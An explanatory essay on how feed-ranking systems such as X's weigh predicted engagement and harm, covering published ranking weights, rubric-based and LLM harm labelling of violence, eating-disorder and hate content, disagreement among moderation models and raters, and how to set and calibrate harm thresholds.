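# Moral Distinctions and Harm Thresholds in Content-Ranking Recommender Systems

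## How a feed is ranked and where harm comes in

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user of a service. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues distinguish recommenders from search engines because recommenders can suggest items without a query. Social media platforms depend on this software because their users write far more than anyone can read. Twitter (now X) users publish roughly 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*.

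Platforms choose those few hundred mainly by predicting engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time. A post that celebrates a killing can draw as much engagement as a news report about it. Most readers would immediately see a normative distinction (a difference that matters morally) between the two, but a ranking system can act on it only after somebody has turned it into a number or a rule.

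### One request, step by step

X offers an unusually clear view of the process because the company publishes its code. xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), the owner's own description, covers the "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. On 13 August 2026 the company added the working weights, the filters and the training code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes what happens each time someone opens the feed:

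1. The system gathers candidates. A component named Thunder fetches recent posts from followed accounts. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search everyone else's posts, and Phoenix cuts millions of possibilities down to a small sample.
2. Filters drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or with words the user has muted. A separate filter reads safety labels and withholds some labelled posts from people who do not follow the author.
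3. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, estimates how likely this user is to take each of a long list of actions on each post: like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute the author, report it.
4. A formula combines these probabilities into one ranking score, the number by which the system sorts the candidates for this user.
5. Further rules adjust the order. Each additional post by the same author has its score multiplied by a shrinking factor, which halves each time down to a floor of 0.25. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another component then spaces out posts that resemble each other.
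6. The app displays the feed, with advertisements between the posts, and records what the user does. The model learns its next predictions from those records.

### The weighted sum

Step 4 is simple arithmetic:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. X revises the weights often. The December values below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which one analyst, Mick, interprets the latest code. Antipov reported the August values.

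| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Send it by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post, a 0.2% chance that they will copy its link, a 0.1% chance that they will mark it "not interested" and a 0.01% chance that they will report it. With the December weights, and leaving out other actions, the post's score is 0.0708 + 0.0400 − 0.0557 − 0.0234 = 0.0317. If the chance of a report doubles to 0.02%, the score drops to 0.0083. Even a very small chance of a bad reaction can therefore sharply lower a post's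 score.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in the August release multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many people missed this, divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct the same mistake. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would barely affect the score. Even with the August weights, the expected reports on an average post subtract less than half of what the expected likes add.

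A weight thus reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, so nobody can read the company's moral priorities directly from the table. The negative weights also track only the chance that this viewer will object, which is narrower than harm. A post that mocks a victim of violence will score well with an audience that enjoys the mockery, because those viewers seldom report it.

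### Why engagement is not a neutral yardstick

Ranking by engagement has a respectable defence. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are shown by what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because survey answers can be poor guides to behaviour. On this view, the feed gives people what they choose, and any other ordering would replace their taste with the company's.

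The defence has a problem even before we look at any evidence, because somebody has to choose which actions count and how much. In Mick's reading, X gives no points for a bookmark and 20 for a copied link, and those numbers don't follow from any fact about users. The actions that are easiest to record may also be the ones people take with the least thought.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that wherever the company drew the line for what it allowed, people engaged more with content the closer it came to that line, even when they said afterwards that they disliked it. If so, moving the line only moves the point where engagement peaks. His remedy was to reduce the distribution of posts as they approached the line. The claim rested on internal research, and the post gave no figures that would let outsiders check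 it. It matters mainly because it was an admission from a company whose revenue depended on engagement.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that outsiders can inspect. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them while collecting them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

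The comparison with a chronological feed matters because it holds constant whom people had chosen to follow. The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet:

- Tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (+0.47 SD), were more partisan (+0.24) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (+0.24).
- They left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17).
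- Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (+0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18).

In the study, engagement ranking matched people's stated preferences slightly better overall but worse for political posts, where it amplified anger far more than any other emotion. The effects were modest. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study covered one period on a platform that has since rebuilt its ranking. The results are still evidence against the idea that the feed merely passes on what people have chosen.

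Ranking by stated preference also has a bias. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, anger and partisanship fell, largely because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's own side declined, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform choosing from millions of posts rather than twenty might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Even so, asking people what they want does not establish what is harmful, especially when the harm falls on somebody else.

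More recent work points to the weight given to replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their personal values and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds' posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (an average rank correlation of 0.30). The values the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts people agreed with. Replies were less aligned with people's values and made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. People may be arguing with posts they detest, and the system may be learning from those replies to show them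 more. The study was observational and did not test that mechanism.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely conceded the point. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a reply in which he called the reply predictor the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. He said that X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He published no data with the statement. If he is right, changing one coefficient greatly reduced the ragebait that millions of people saw each day, without anyone having to label posts as angry.

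### Where else a moral judgement can enter

Such a judgement can also enter through the filters in step 2. X's labels cover spam, malicious links, sexual material, graphic violence, hateful and violent speech, impersonation and more. A post that fails a filter never reaches the formula, so the filter is a hard limit that no amount of predicted engagement can outweigh. Which posts fail depends on the cutoff at which each label applies. *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the published code, reports that X has blanked out several severity cutoffs and left out the instructions given to its labelling model. If that is accurate, outsiders can see that a limit exists but can't tell from the code where it is set.

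Training labels have a less visible effect. The logs record furious and affectionate replies alike as replies, so a model trained on them will favour posts likely to draw either. A company can correct for this by labelling the posts themselves. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and its code describes a rule that excludes predicted replies when the system ranks a labelled post. It is unclear whether the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule reflects a judgement about how a post got its engagement, which the predicted probability of a reply doesn't capture.

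The reordering rules in step 5 limit one author's share of the feed, which is a decision about fairness to other authors. Mick also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks. X's code labels this "negativity", but an urgent flood warning might well attract reposts in the same proportion.

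### What a platform can do to a post, and on what grounds

Removal takes a post off the platform for everyone. Demotion lowers its place in the ranking, though a user who scrolls far enough may still see it. Non-recommendation keeps the post out of strangers' feeds while followers can still see it. X uses non-recommendation for several of its labels. Antipov points out that the author still sees the post on their profile and regular readers still respond, but new viewers stop coming. Complaints of "shadowbanning" often begin with this experience. X now lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach.

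The grounds for acting differ as much as the measures do, and public argument often runs them together.

- Illegal content breaks the law of a particular place. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, but much other speech is lawful in one country and banned in the next. X has begun to tell authors when local law has reduced a post's visibility, as Washenko (2026), in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*, reports.
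- Rule-breaking content violates the platform's own terms. Spam is the everyday example, and most of it is perfectly legal.
- Borderline content comes close to breaking those terms without doing so. This is the material that Zuckerberg described.
- Unwanted content is whatever this user would rather not see, such as football results before the match is over on their television. A tap on "not interested" records that and nothing more.
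- Harmful content damages someone: the viewer, a person in the video, or a third party who never opens the app.

A post can belong to several of these groups or only to the last. Diet videos, for example, may be legal and within the rules but dangerous to a person who watches them eagerly. Stray and colleagues stress that the values at stake conflict, as free expression does with safety and individual well-being does with that of society, so a platform that acts on harm must also decide how much of another value to give up.

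### Three posts

Three invented posts serve as a running example. Engagement here means the whole weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The harm score is a model's estimate of how likely a post is to fit a harm category, or how strongly it fits. The category in this example is the glorification of violence.

| Post | Content | Engagement | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clip of a street beating with an admiring caption | 0.9 | 0.6 |
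| B | News report on the same beating | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| C | Photographs of a village fair | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Ranking by engagement alone puts A first, then B, then C. Suppose the platform sets a harm threshold, the harm score at which the system must act, and withholds every post at or above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the admiring clip (A) is withheld and the news report (B) leads the feed. At 0.7, the clip returns to first place. A and B show the same event and may share footage, so the gap between their harm scores of 0.6 and 0.05 has to come from a model that can distinguish praise from reporting, and someone must first define what counts as praise.

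## Turning a moral distinction into a label

To separate a clip praising violence from a news report about it, a platform's staff start by defining a concept such as glorifying violence. They expand the definition into a rubric, the written instructions that people or models follow to label content, and people use it to label a sample of posts. Engineers then either train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on those labels or give the rubric to a large language model (LLM) and check its answers against the human labels. Both methods produce a harm score for each new post, and each stage can lose part of the original concept.

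### What gets lost on the way to a score

Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, is a useful example of the losses because researchers have studied it heavily. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared Perspective's design with the standards that social scientists set for measuring instruments.

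Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition includes an effect on readers that may not occur. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxicity evidently keeps some readers there.

The definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the rubric let raters mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. The model received a short text without information about its author, target or surrounding conversation, and it scored only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts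 with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

The losses grow when someone borrows the score for a neighbouring concept. Researchers usually report accuracy as F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and recall (R, the share of deserving items that the system flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. No cutoff they tried scored above 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

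### Eight attitudes in one number

Platforms may not need to write their definitions from scratch. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues note that social scientists have spent decades refining and testing theirs. They propose choosing an established construct, adapting it into a prompt for an LLM, testing the model's ratings against human ones, and adding the ratings to the ranking. They also warn that no measure fully captures a value, so a system built to maximise the measure may raise it without serving the value.

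Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) followed this approach in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They call a ranking goal built from a social-science construct a "societal objective function". They chose a scale of antidemocratic attitudes from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, a study of more than 32,000 Americans by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues.

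The scale measures people's beliefs, so to rate posts, Jia and colleagues asked how far each post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on all eight attitudes and added the ratings into a total between 8 and 24. GPT-4 then rated posts using the same rubric, and the team compared its ratings with the human ones on 200 posts that they had not used to refine the prompts. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

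| Attitude | Meaning | Two people | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | 0.80 | about 0 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | 0.80 | 0.32 |
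| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Total score | Sum of the eight ratings | 0.90 | 0.78 |

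GPT-4 agreed well with the human raters on the total but very poorly on undemocratic practices. The raters gave about 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, 1, for that attitude, so always answering 1 would have matched them on about 99% of the posts. GPT-4 matched them on 72.5%.

The rubric's wording may explain why. A post gets a 2 for supporting undemocratic practices if it contains partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration", even if it supports nothing undemocratic. GPT-4 may have followed this instruction, while the human raters apparently used common sense.

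Emotion or exaggeration counts in all eight prompts. On a literal reading of the rubric, a grief-stricken post about a factory closure that insults nobody gets a 2 on six of the eight attitudes, for a total of at least 14, while a flat statement of the same facts gets 8. Two of the attitudes, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, have identical tests, so the same words count twice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and they recommend balancing several values rather than maximising one.

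They also tested whether using the label to change people's feeds reduced partisan hostility. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to read 60 political posts in one of six arrangements or to read no feed. Participants then rated their feelings about the other party on a 101-point scale. People whose feed put high-scoring posts at the bottom were 5.0 points less hostile than people whose feed ranked posts by engagement, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Replacing the high-scoring posts lowered hostility by 4.5 points. Neither change reduced satisfaction with the feed or measurably affected time spent. In June the team repeated the test on 558 new people using GPT-4's ratings, and hostility fell by 5.5 points.

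However, a plain chronological feed lowered hostility by 4.8 points compared with engagement ranking, and seeing no feed lowered it by 8.1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by engagement than for this particular label. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. The feeds were also entirely political, and people read them for a few minutes. A later field experiment is important because it applied the same label to people's own feeds.

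A ranking system could also make people feel warmer towards the other party without protecting democracy, the value that the label is supposed to serve. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, a review of the research, found little evidence of a direct link between partisan hostility and democratic backsliding, although it concluded that hostility has probably made democracy harder to run.

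### Reporting violence or glorifying it

Jia and colleagues' prompt for partisan violence shows that a reasonable-looking rubric can easily miss a normative distinction. It lists three cues: support for partisan violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of them gets a 1, one with name-calling or emotion but no support for violence gets a 2, and one with all three gets a 3.

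Suppose someone attacks a political party's office. A sober news report gets a 1, a furious post that calls the other party idiots gets a 2, and an insulting rant that cheers the attack gets a 3. The rubric has no rating for a calm post that supports the violence without insults or emotion by arguing that the attackers were right, so a rater has to improvise. The prompt for social distance has the opposite fault. It counts events such as mass shootings towards the top rating, so a report can move closer to that rating just by covering one.

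A better rubric would have separate questions for whether a post shows violence, whether it expresses approval of it, and whether it invites others to repeat it. Either of the first two can occur without the other, as when a post includes footage of a beating but expresses no approval. *xList-Hate* (2026) takes this approach to hate speech by splitting the definition into a checklist.

Even a good checklist can only use what the scorer receives. The cues that would settle a case often lie outside the post:

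| Where the cue lies | Violence | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| In the item | Caption, commentary, music, slow-motion replays, attention to the victim | Mention of treatment, instructions to copy, thinness presented as a goal |
| The speaker | A reporter, a witness, or the group that carried out the attack | A clinician, someone in recovery, or an account that collects images of thin bodies |
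| The audience | Viewers who want news, or fans of the attackers | Readers who want support, or readers who want a target |
| Later use | A fan account cuts the broadcast into a tribute | A stranger reposts an old photograph as an ideal |

An armed group can film its own attack in the style of a news bulletin, and a witness may upload raw, uncaptioned footage of a crime so that people see the evidence. A model given only the footage could easily mislabel both.

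There is little direct evidence on how well scorers separate reporting from praise. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers ran several LLMs on 1,000 Bluesky posts from verified news media, governments, universities and similar organisations, and the models flagged none. This is reassuring about ordinary news, but the researchers did not select the posts for violence, so few may have been hard cases.

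### Recovery from an eating disorder or its promotion

Suppose two people post photographs of themselves at their thinnest. One writes about a year of treatment and a first relaxed lunch with her sister, while the other lists what she ate each day to look like that. The posts share a subject, a kind of image and much of their vocabulary, so a keyword filter will treat them alike. A person can tell them apart by asking whether the post presents an eating disorder as something to leave behind or something to achieve, and whether a reader could use it as a guide.

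A post about recovering from an eating disorder is harder to label if it includes the author's lowest weight. One reader may find it honest and encouraging, while another who is still ill may take the number as a target. A label based only on the post can't be right for both readers. A rubric can classify such numbers as harmful whatever the author meant, but this will also limit many sincere accounts of recovery.

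The scorer may not receive the relevant part of the item. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) opens with a teenager who likes fitness videos and gets recommendations that promote eating disorders. In the paper's experiments, the LLM received only the written descriptions of the YouTube videos, and an uploader can write a harmless description for a harmful video.

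Fuller instructions help with ambiguous wording. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a short definition and expands it into a detailed policy. With the longer policy, average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small LLM and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. The gains were largest in categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm, where a short definition leaves the most open to interpretation. But even a detailed policy doesn't identify who is speaking, so the model must be given that information separately.

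### Three kinds of scorer

A fixed classifier such as Perspective applies the same concept for every customer. It is cheap to run and returns a score in about a tenth of a second, but a platform whose rules differ from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity can do little except choose a different cutoff. A model trained on one policy can fit that policy closely, but may need new training if the rules change. If the platform uses an LLM that takes the policy text as input, it can change the standard by editing that text.

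Majumdar and colleagues compared the approaches on Bluesky, whose policy runs to about 3,000 words. (Meta's runs to about 26,000.) Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network:

| Scorer | Source of its standard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Training on a fixed list of harms | 0.14 |
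| Bluesky's own system | Automated classifiers and human moderators | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's policy text | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 | Bluesky's policy text | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | Bluesky's policy text | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's policy text | 0.60 |

Llama Guard did much worse than the general-purpose model it was built from, which scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Its safety training had apparently made it less able to apply rules written by others.

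The ranking of the LLMs is less certain than it looks in the table, because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught roughly 18 of about 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, so a handful of posts could change its score noticeably. Bluesky's system made no false positives on this sample but caught only 12% of the violations, which may partly reflect a decision to act only in clear cases. The researchers also used their own reading of the policy as the correct answer, and they judged about 16% of the posts Bluesky had already labelled to be safe.

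A specialised model can still outperform others on the task it was built for. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a classifier for chatbot conversations. In its developers' tests, it reached an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on the chatbot's replies, more than 10 points ahead of other dedicated safety models. General-purpose LLMs came closer but used about 5 to 14 times as much computing per item. The comparison favoured the new classifier because the models that could accept instructions were given its developers' own policy. The scores also don't measure performance on social media posts, where violations are much rarer and a good F1 is harder to reach.

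On Bluesky, the LLMs flagged far more posts than people did when given only the labels' names and short descriptions. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing Gemini 3.5 past decisions instead of rules worked almost as well (F1 of 0.59), at about three times the cost and time.

Speed remains a problem. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts with images per minute in these tests. At that rate, keeping up with X's roughly 400 million posts a day would take nearly 5,700 copies running at once. Jia and colleagues suggest using an LLM's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model. This makes large-scale scoring practical, but the smaller model also learns the LLM's mistakes.

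### When the scorers disagree

A platform's choice of scorer can matter as much as its choice of rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, made by combining the names of 125 groups of people with fixed hateful, neutral and positive phrases. This let them change the target and keep everything else the same.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Hate aimed at "woke people" scored 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 on Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The systems generally scored hate based on race, gender or sexual orientation higher than identical phrases about education or class.

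Some of this spread arises because the systems use their scales differently, so one company's 0.6 may mean the same as another's 0.9. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's own. But the yes-or-no verdicts differed too, and a single LLM's threshold for calling a sentence hateful could be higher for one group than for another. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) attributes differences between models to censorship in the deployed systems, rather than to safety training alone.

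A shared rubric probably improves agreement. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, on the set of posts that divided them most. They still differed systematically, for instance over whether a post was rude or fell within an exception. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules when explaining its decisions on that set, so a rule in the policy may not affect the label.

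### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Members of a group often use a slur for it among themselves as a joke or a sign of affection, but the same word from a stranger can be a threat. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. A system that bases its score on the slur will penalize reclaimed uses, while one that bases it on the friendly sentence around the slur will let through sarcastic abuse. Neither can get every case right because the sentence doesn't identify the speaker.

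Perspective made similar errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which it over-flagged reclaimed slurs, treated replies opposing hate as hateful, and missed hate that takes background knowledge to recognize.

Giving a scorer the speaker's identity can create another kind of unfairness. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either by stating it or through the style of writing. The additions flipped some of the LLMs' verdicts, and the share of flips differed between ethnicities. Larger models' verdicts flipped less often. A platform therefore wants a scorer to use identity only when it changes what a slur means, which is harder to write as an instruction than a general request to consider the context.

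### Should the majority decide?

Human raters don't supply a neutral standard either. *xList-Hate* cites research in which people's judgements of hate speech varied with their background and group membership, while the biases of LLMs reflected their training. Jia and colleagues' two raters agreed closely, but they had developed the rubric together. Their agreement shows that trained people can apply the rubric consistently, but not whether the wider public would accept the result.

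The usual way to settle a contested item is to take the majority's label, which cancels out careless mistakes and produces one standard that a platform can publish and apply to everyone. Fasching and Lelkes worry that moderation looks arbitrary when the outcome depends on which system a platform uses. They recommend common benchmarks and combining several models to reduce the differences, an approach that treats disagreement mostly as a fault to repair.

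A majority of raters can be consistently wrong about a minority. Suppose 10% of raters belong to the group that a slur targets and recognise a reclaimed use, while everyone else calls it hateful. If a platform draws five raters at random for each post, members of the group will form a majority on fewer than 1 panel in 100. Drawing more raters per post from the same pool makes the error more consistent. Majumdar and colleagues describe some of the differences between their models as pluralism, because the models cited different parts of the same policy. Replacing human raters with an LLM may hide the problem. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs narrowed the range of views found in their training data and dropped the rarer ones.

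Several methods preserve more of the disagreement among raters than a majority vote does. The simplest is to train the model to predict the share of raters who would call an item harmful. If six out of ten do, the label is 0.6 instead of 1, which distinguishes the item from one that all ten call harmful. But the label does not show which raters disagreed, and a platform may mistake the lower number for a milder harm.

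Another method estimates how strict each rater is and corrects for it, as an exam board adjusts for severe markers. This works only if raters agree on what the words mean and differ just in strictness. A third method predicts the verdicts of different groups separately, so a platform could, for example, give more weight to the people a slur targets.

How a platform should combine raters' labels depends on why the raters disagree. Better instructions and a majority vote are sensible if raters have misread a sentence or the rubric is vague. But if they understand the post and hold different values, the winning label just reflects the majority's values. Predicting each group's labels separately makes the choice of whose values to use visible, but people within a group disagree too, and small groups may supply too few labels to train on. The platform would also have to ask raters about their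 ethnicity, sexuality or history of illness, which many may prefer not to disclose.

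## Choosing the threshold

Once a model has produced a harm score, somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which depends on what the system does to the post.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose the harm score p is the true probability that a post is harmful, and the platform can either demote the post or leave it alone. Let c_FP be the loss from demoting a harmless post (a false positive) and c_FN the loss from leaving a harmful post alone (a false negative). For now, correct decisions have zero loss.

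- If the platform demotes the post, it is wrong only when the post is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · c_FP.
- If the platform leaves the post alone, it is wrong only when the post is harmful, so the expected cost is p · c_FN.

Demotion is the cheaper option when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a wrongful demotion, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The platform should then demote even posts that are 95% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

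The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful action is relative to a missed harm, so anyone can work backwards from a threshold to the ratio that would justify it. A threshold of t makes sense if a wrongful action is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed harm.

| Threshold | How bad a wrongful action is, compared with a missed harm |
|---|---|
| 0.048 | One twentieth as bad |
| 0.5 | Equally bad |
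| 0.7 | 2.3 times as bad |
| 0.8 | 4 times as bad |
| 0.95 | 19 times as bad |

Some thresholds used in practice are high. Citing internal documents, Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters that Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. It charges likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates as a penalty. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) cites an allegation by people suing Meta that its classifiers automatically deleted posts glorifying self-harm only at 94% certainty. Taken alone, the 94% threshold implies that a wrongful deletion is nearly 16 times as bad as leaving such a post up. It would be easier to defend if Meta sent posts with lower scores to human reviewers or moved them down the feed.

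A high threshold can also reflect the company's own losses. Elkan's general formula includes the costs of correct decisions:

threshold = (c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FP − c_TN + c_FN − c_TP)

Here c_TP is the cost that remains after the platform acts on a harmful item, and c_TN is the cost of leaving a harmless one alone. Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, a platform that bans an advertiser loses that advertiser's spending whether or not the advertiser is a fraud, so if it counts lost revenue, it must include it in both c_FP and c_TP.

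Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of damage to the advertiser, and a missed scam does 20 units of damage to its victims. If the company ignores its own revenue, the threshold is 0.048. If it also counts 19 units of lost revenue for each ban, the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 20 − 19), or 0.95. The same threshold can therefore come from great concern for innocent advertisers or from valuing the money that guilty ones pay. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta set a "guardrail" of 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million, on what it would give up to crack down on suspicious advertisements. Revenue evidently limited enforcement, but this doesn't show how Meta arrived at 95%.

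### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule that weighs false positives against false negatives works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Many scores aren't calibrated. Jia and colleagues' total score measures how strongly a post fits antidemocratic attitudes, rather than the probability that it is harmful, so the relative weight of the two errors doesn't translate into a cutoff on that scale.

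A model can also rank posts correctly while getting the probabilities wrong. Elkan describes a simple classifier, naive Bayes, that tends to rank correctly but usually gives estimates too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the equivalent cutoff by experiment.

The mix of training examples is another source of error. Harmful posts are rare, so developers may train a model on a sample that contains far more of them than a real feed does. Elkan shows how to correct the scores afterwards. The correction is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

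true odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in the feed / odds of harm in the training data)

Suppose half the training posts were harmful, but only 0.5% of posts in the feed are. The odds of harm are then 1 in the training data and about 0.005 in the feed, so the odds implied by a raw score must be multiplied by 0.005. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9, which become about 0.045, or a probability of 4.3%. This is just below the 0.048 threshold, and the right cutoff on the raw score is about 0.91. A platform that applied 0.048 directly to the raw scores would demote posts with as little as a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmful.

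The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless posts have changed, and that each kind looks the same as it did in training. New slang or a new kind of video can easily make that assumption false.

A model's harm scores can be well calibrated across a whole platform but wrong for particular groups. If the model overstates the harm in posts written in one dialect and understates it in another, the errors may cancel out in the average. The same threshold will then be too strict for one group and too lax for the other. To detect this, the platform has to check the scores against human labels for each group separately.

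### When harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 posts shown belong to a harm category, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless posts. It flags 450 harmful posts and 1,990 harmless ones, so about 82% of its flags are wrong.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
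| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged posts, about 18%, are harmful. Catching every harmful post would raise that share only to 20%. Cutting the error rate on harmless posts from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%, because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones.

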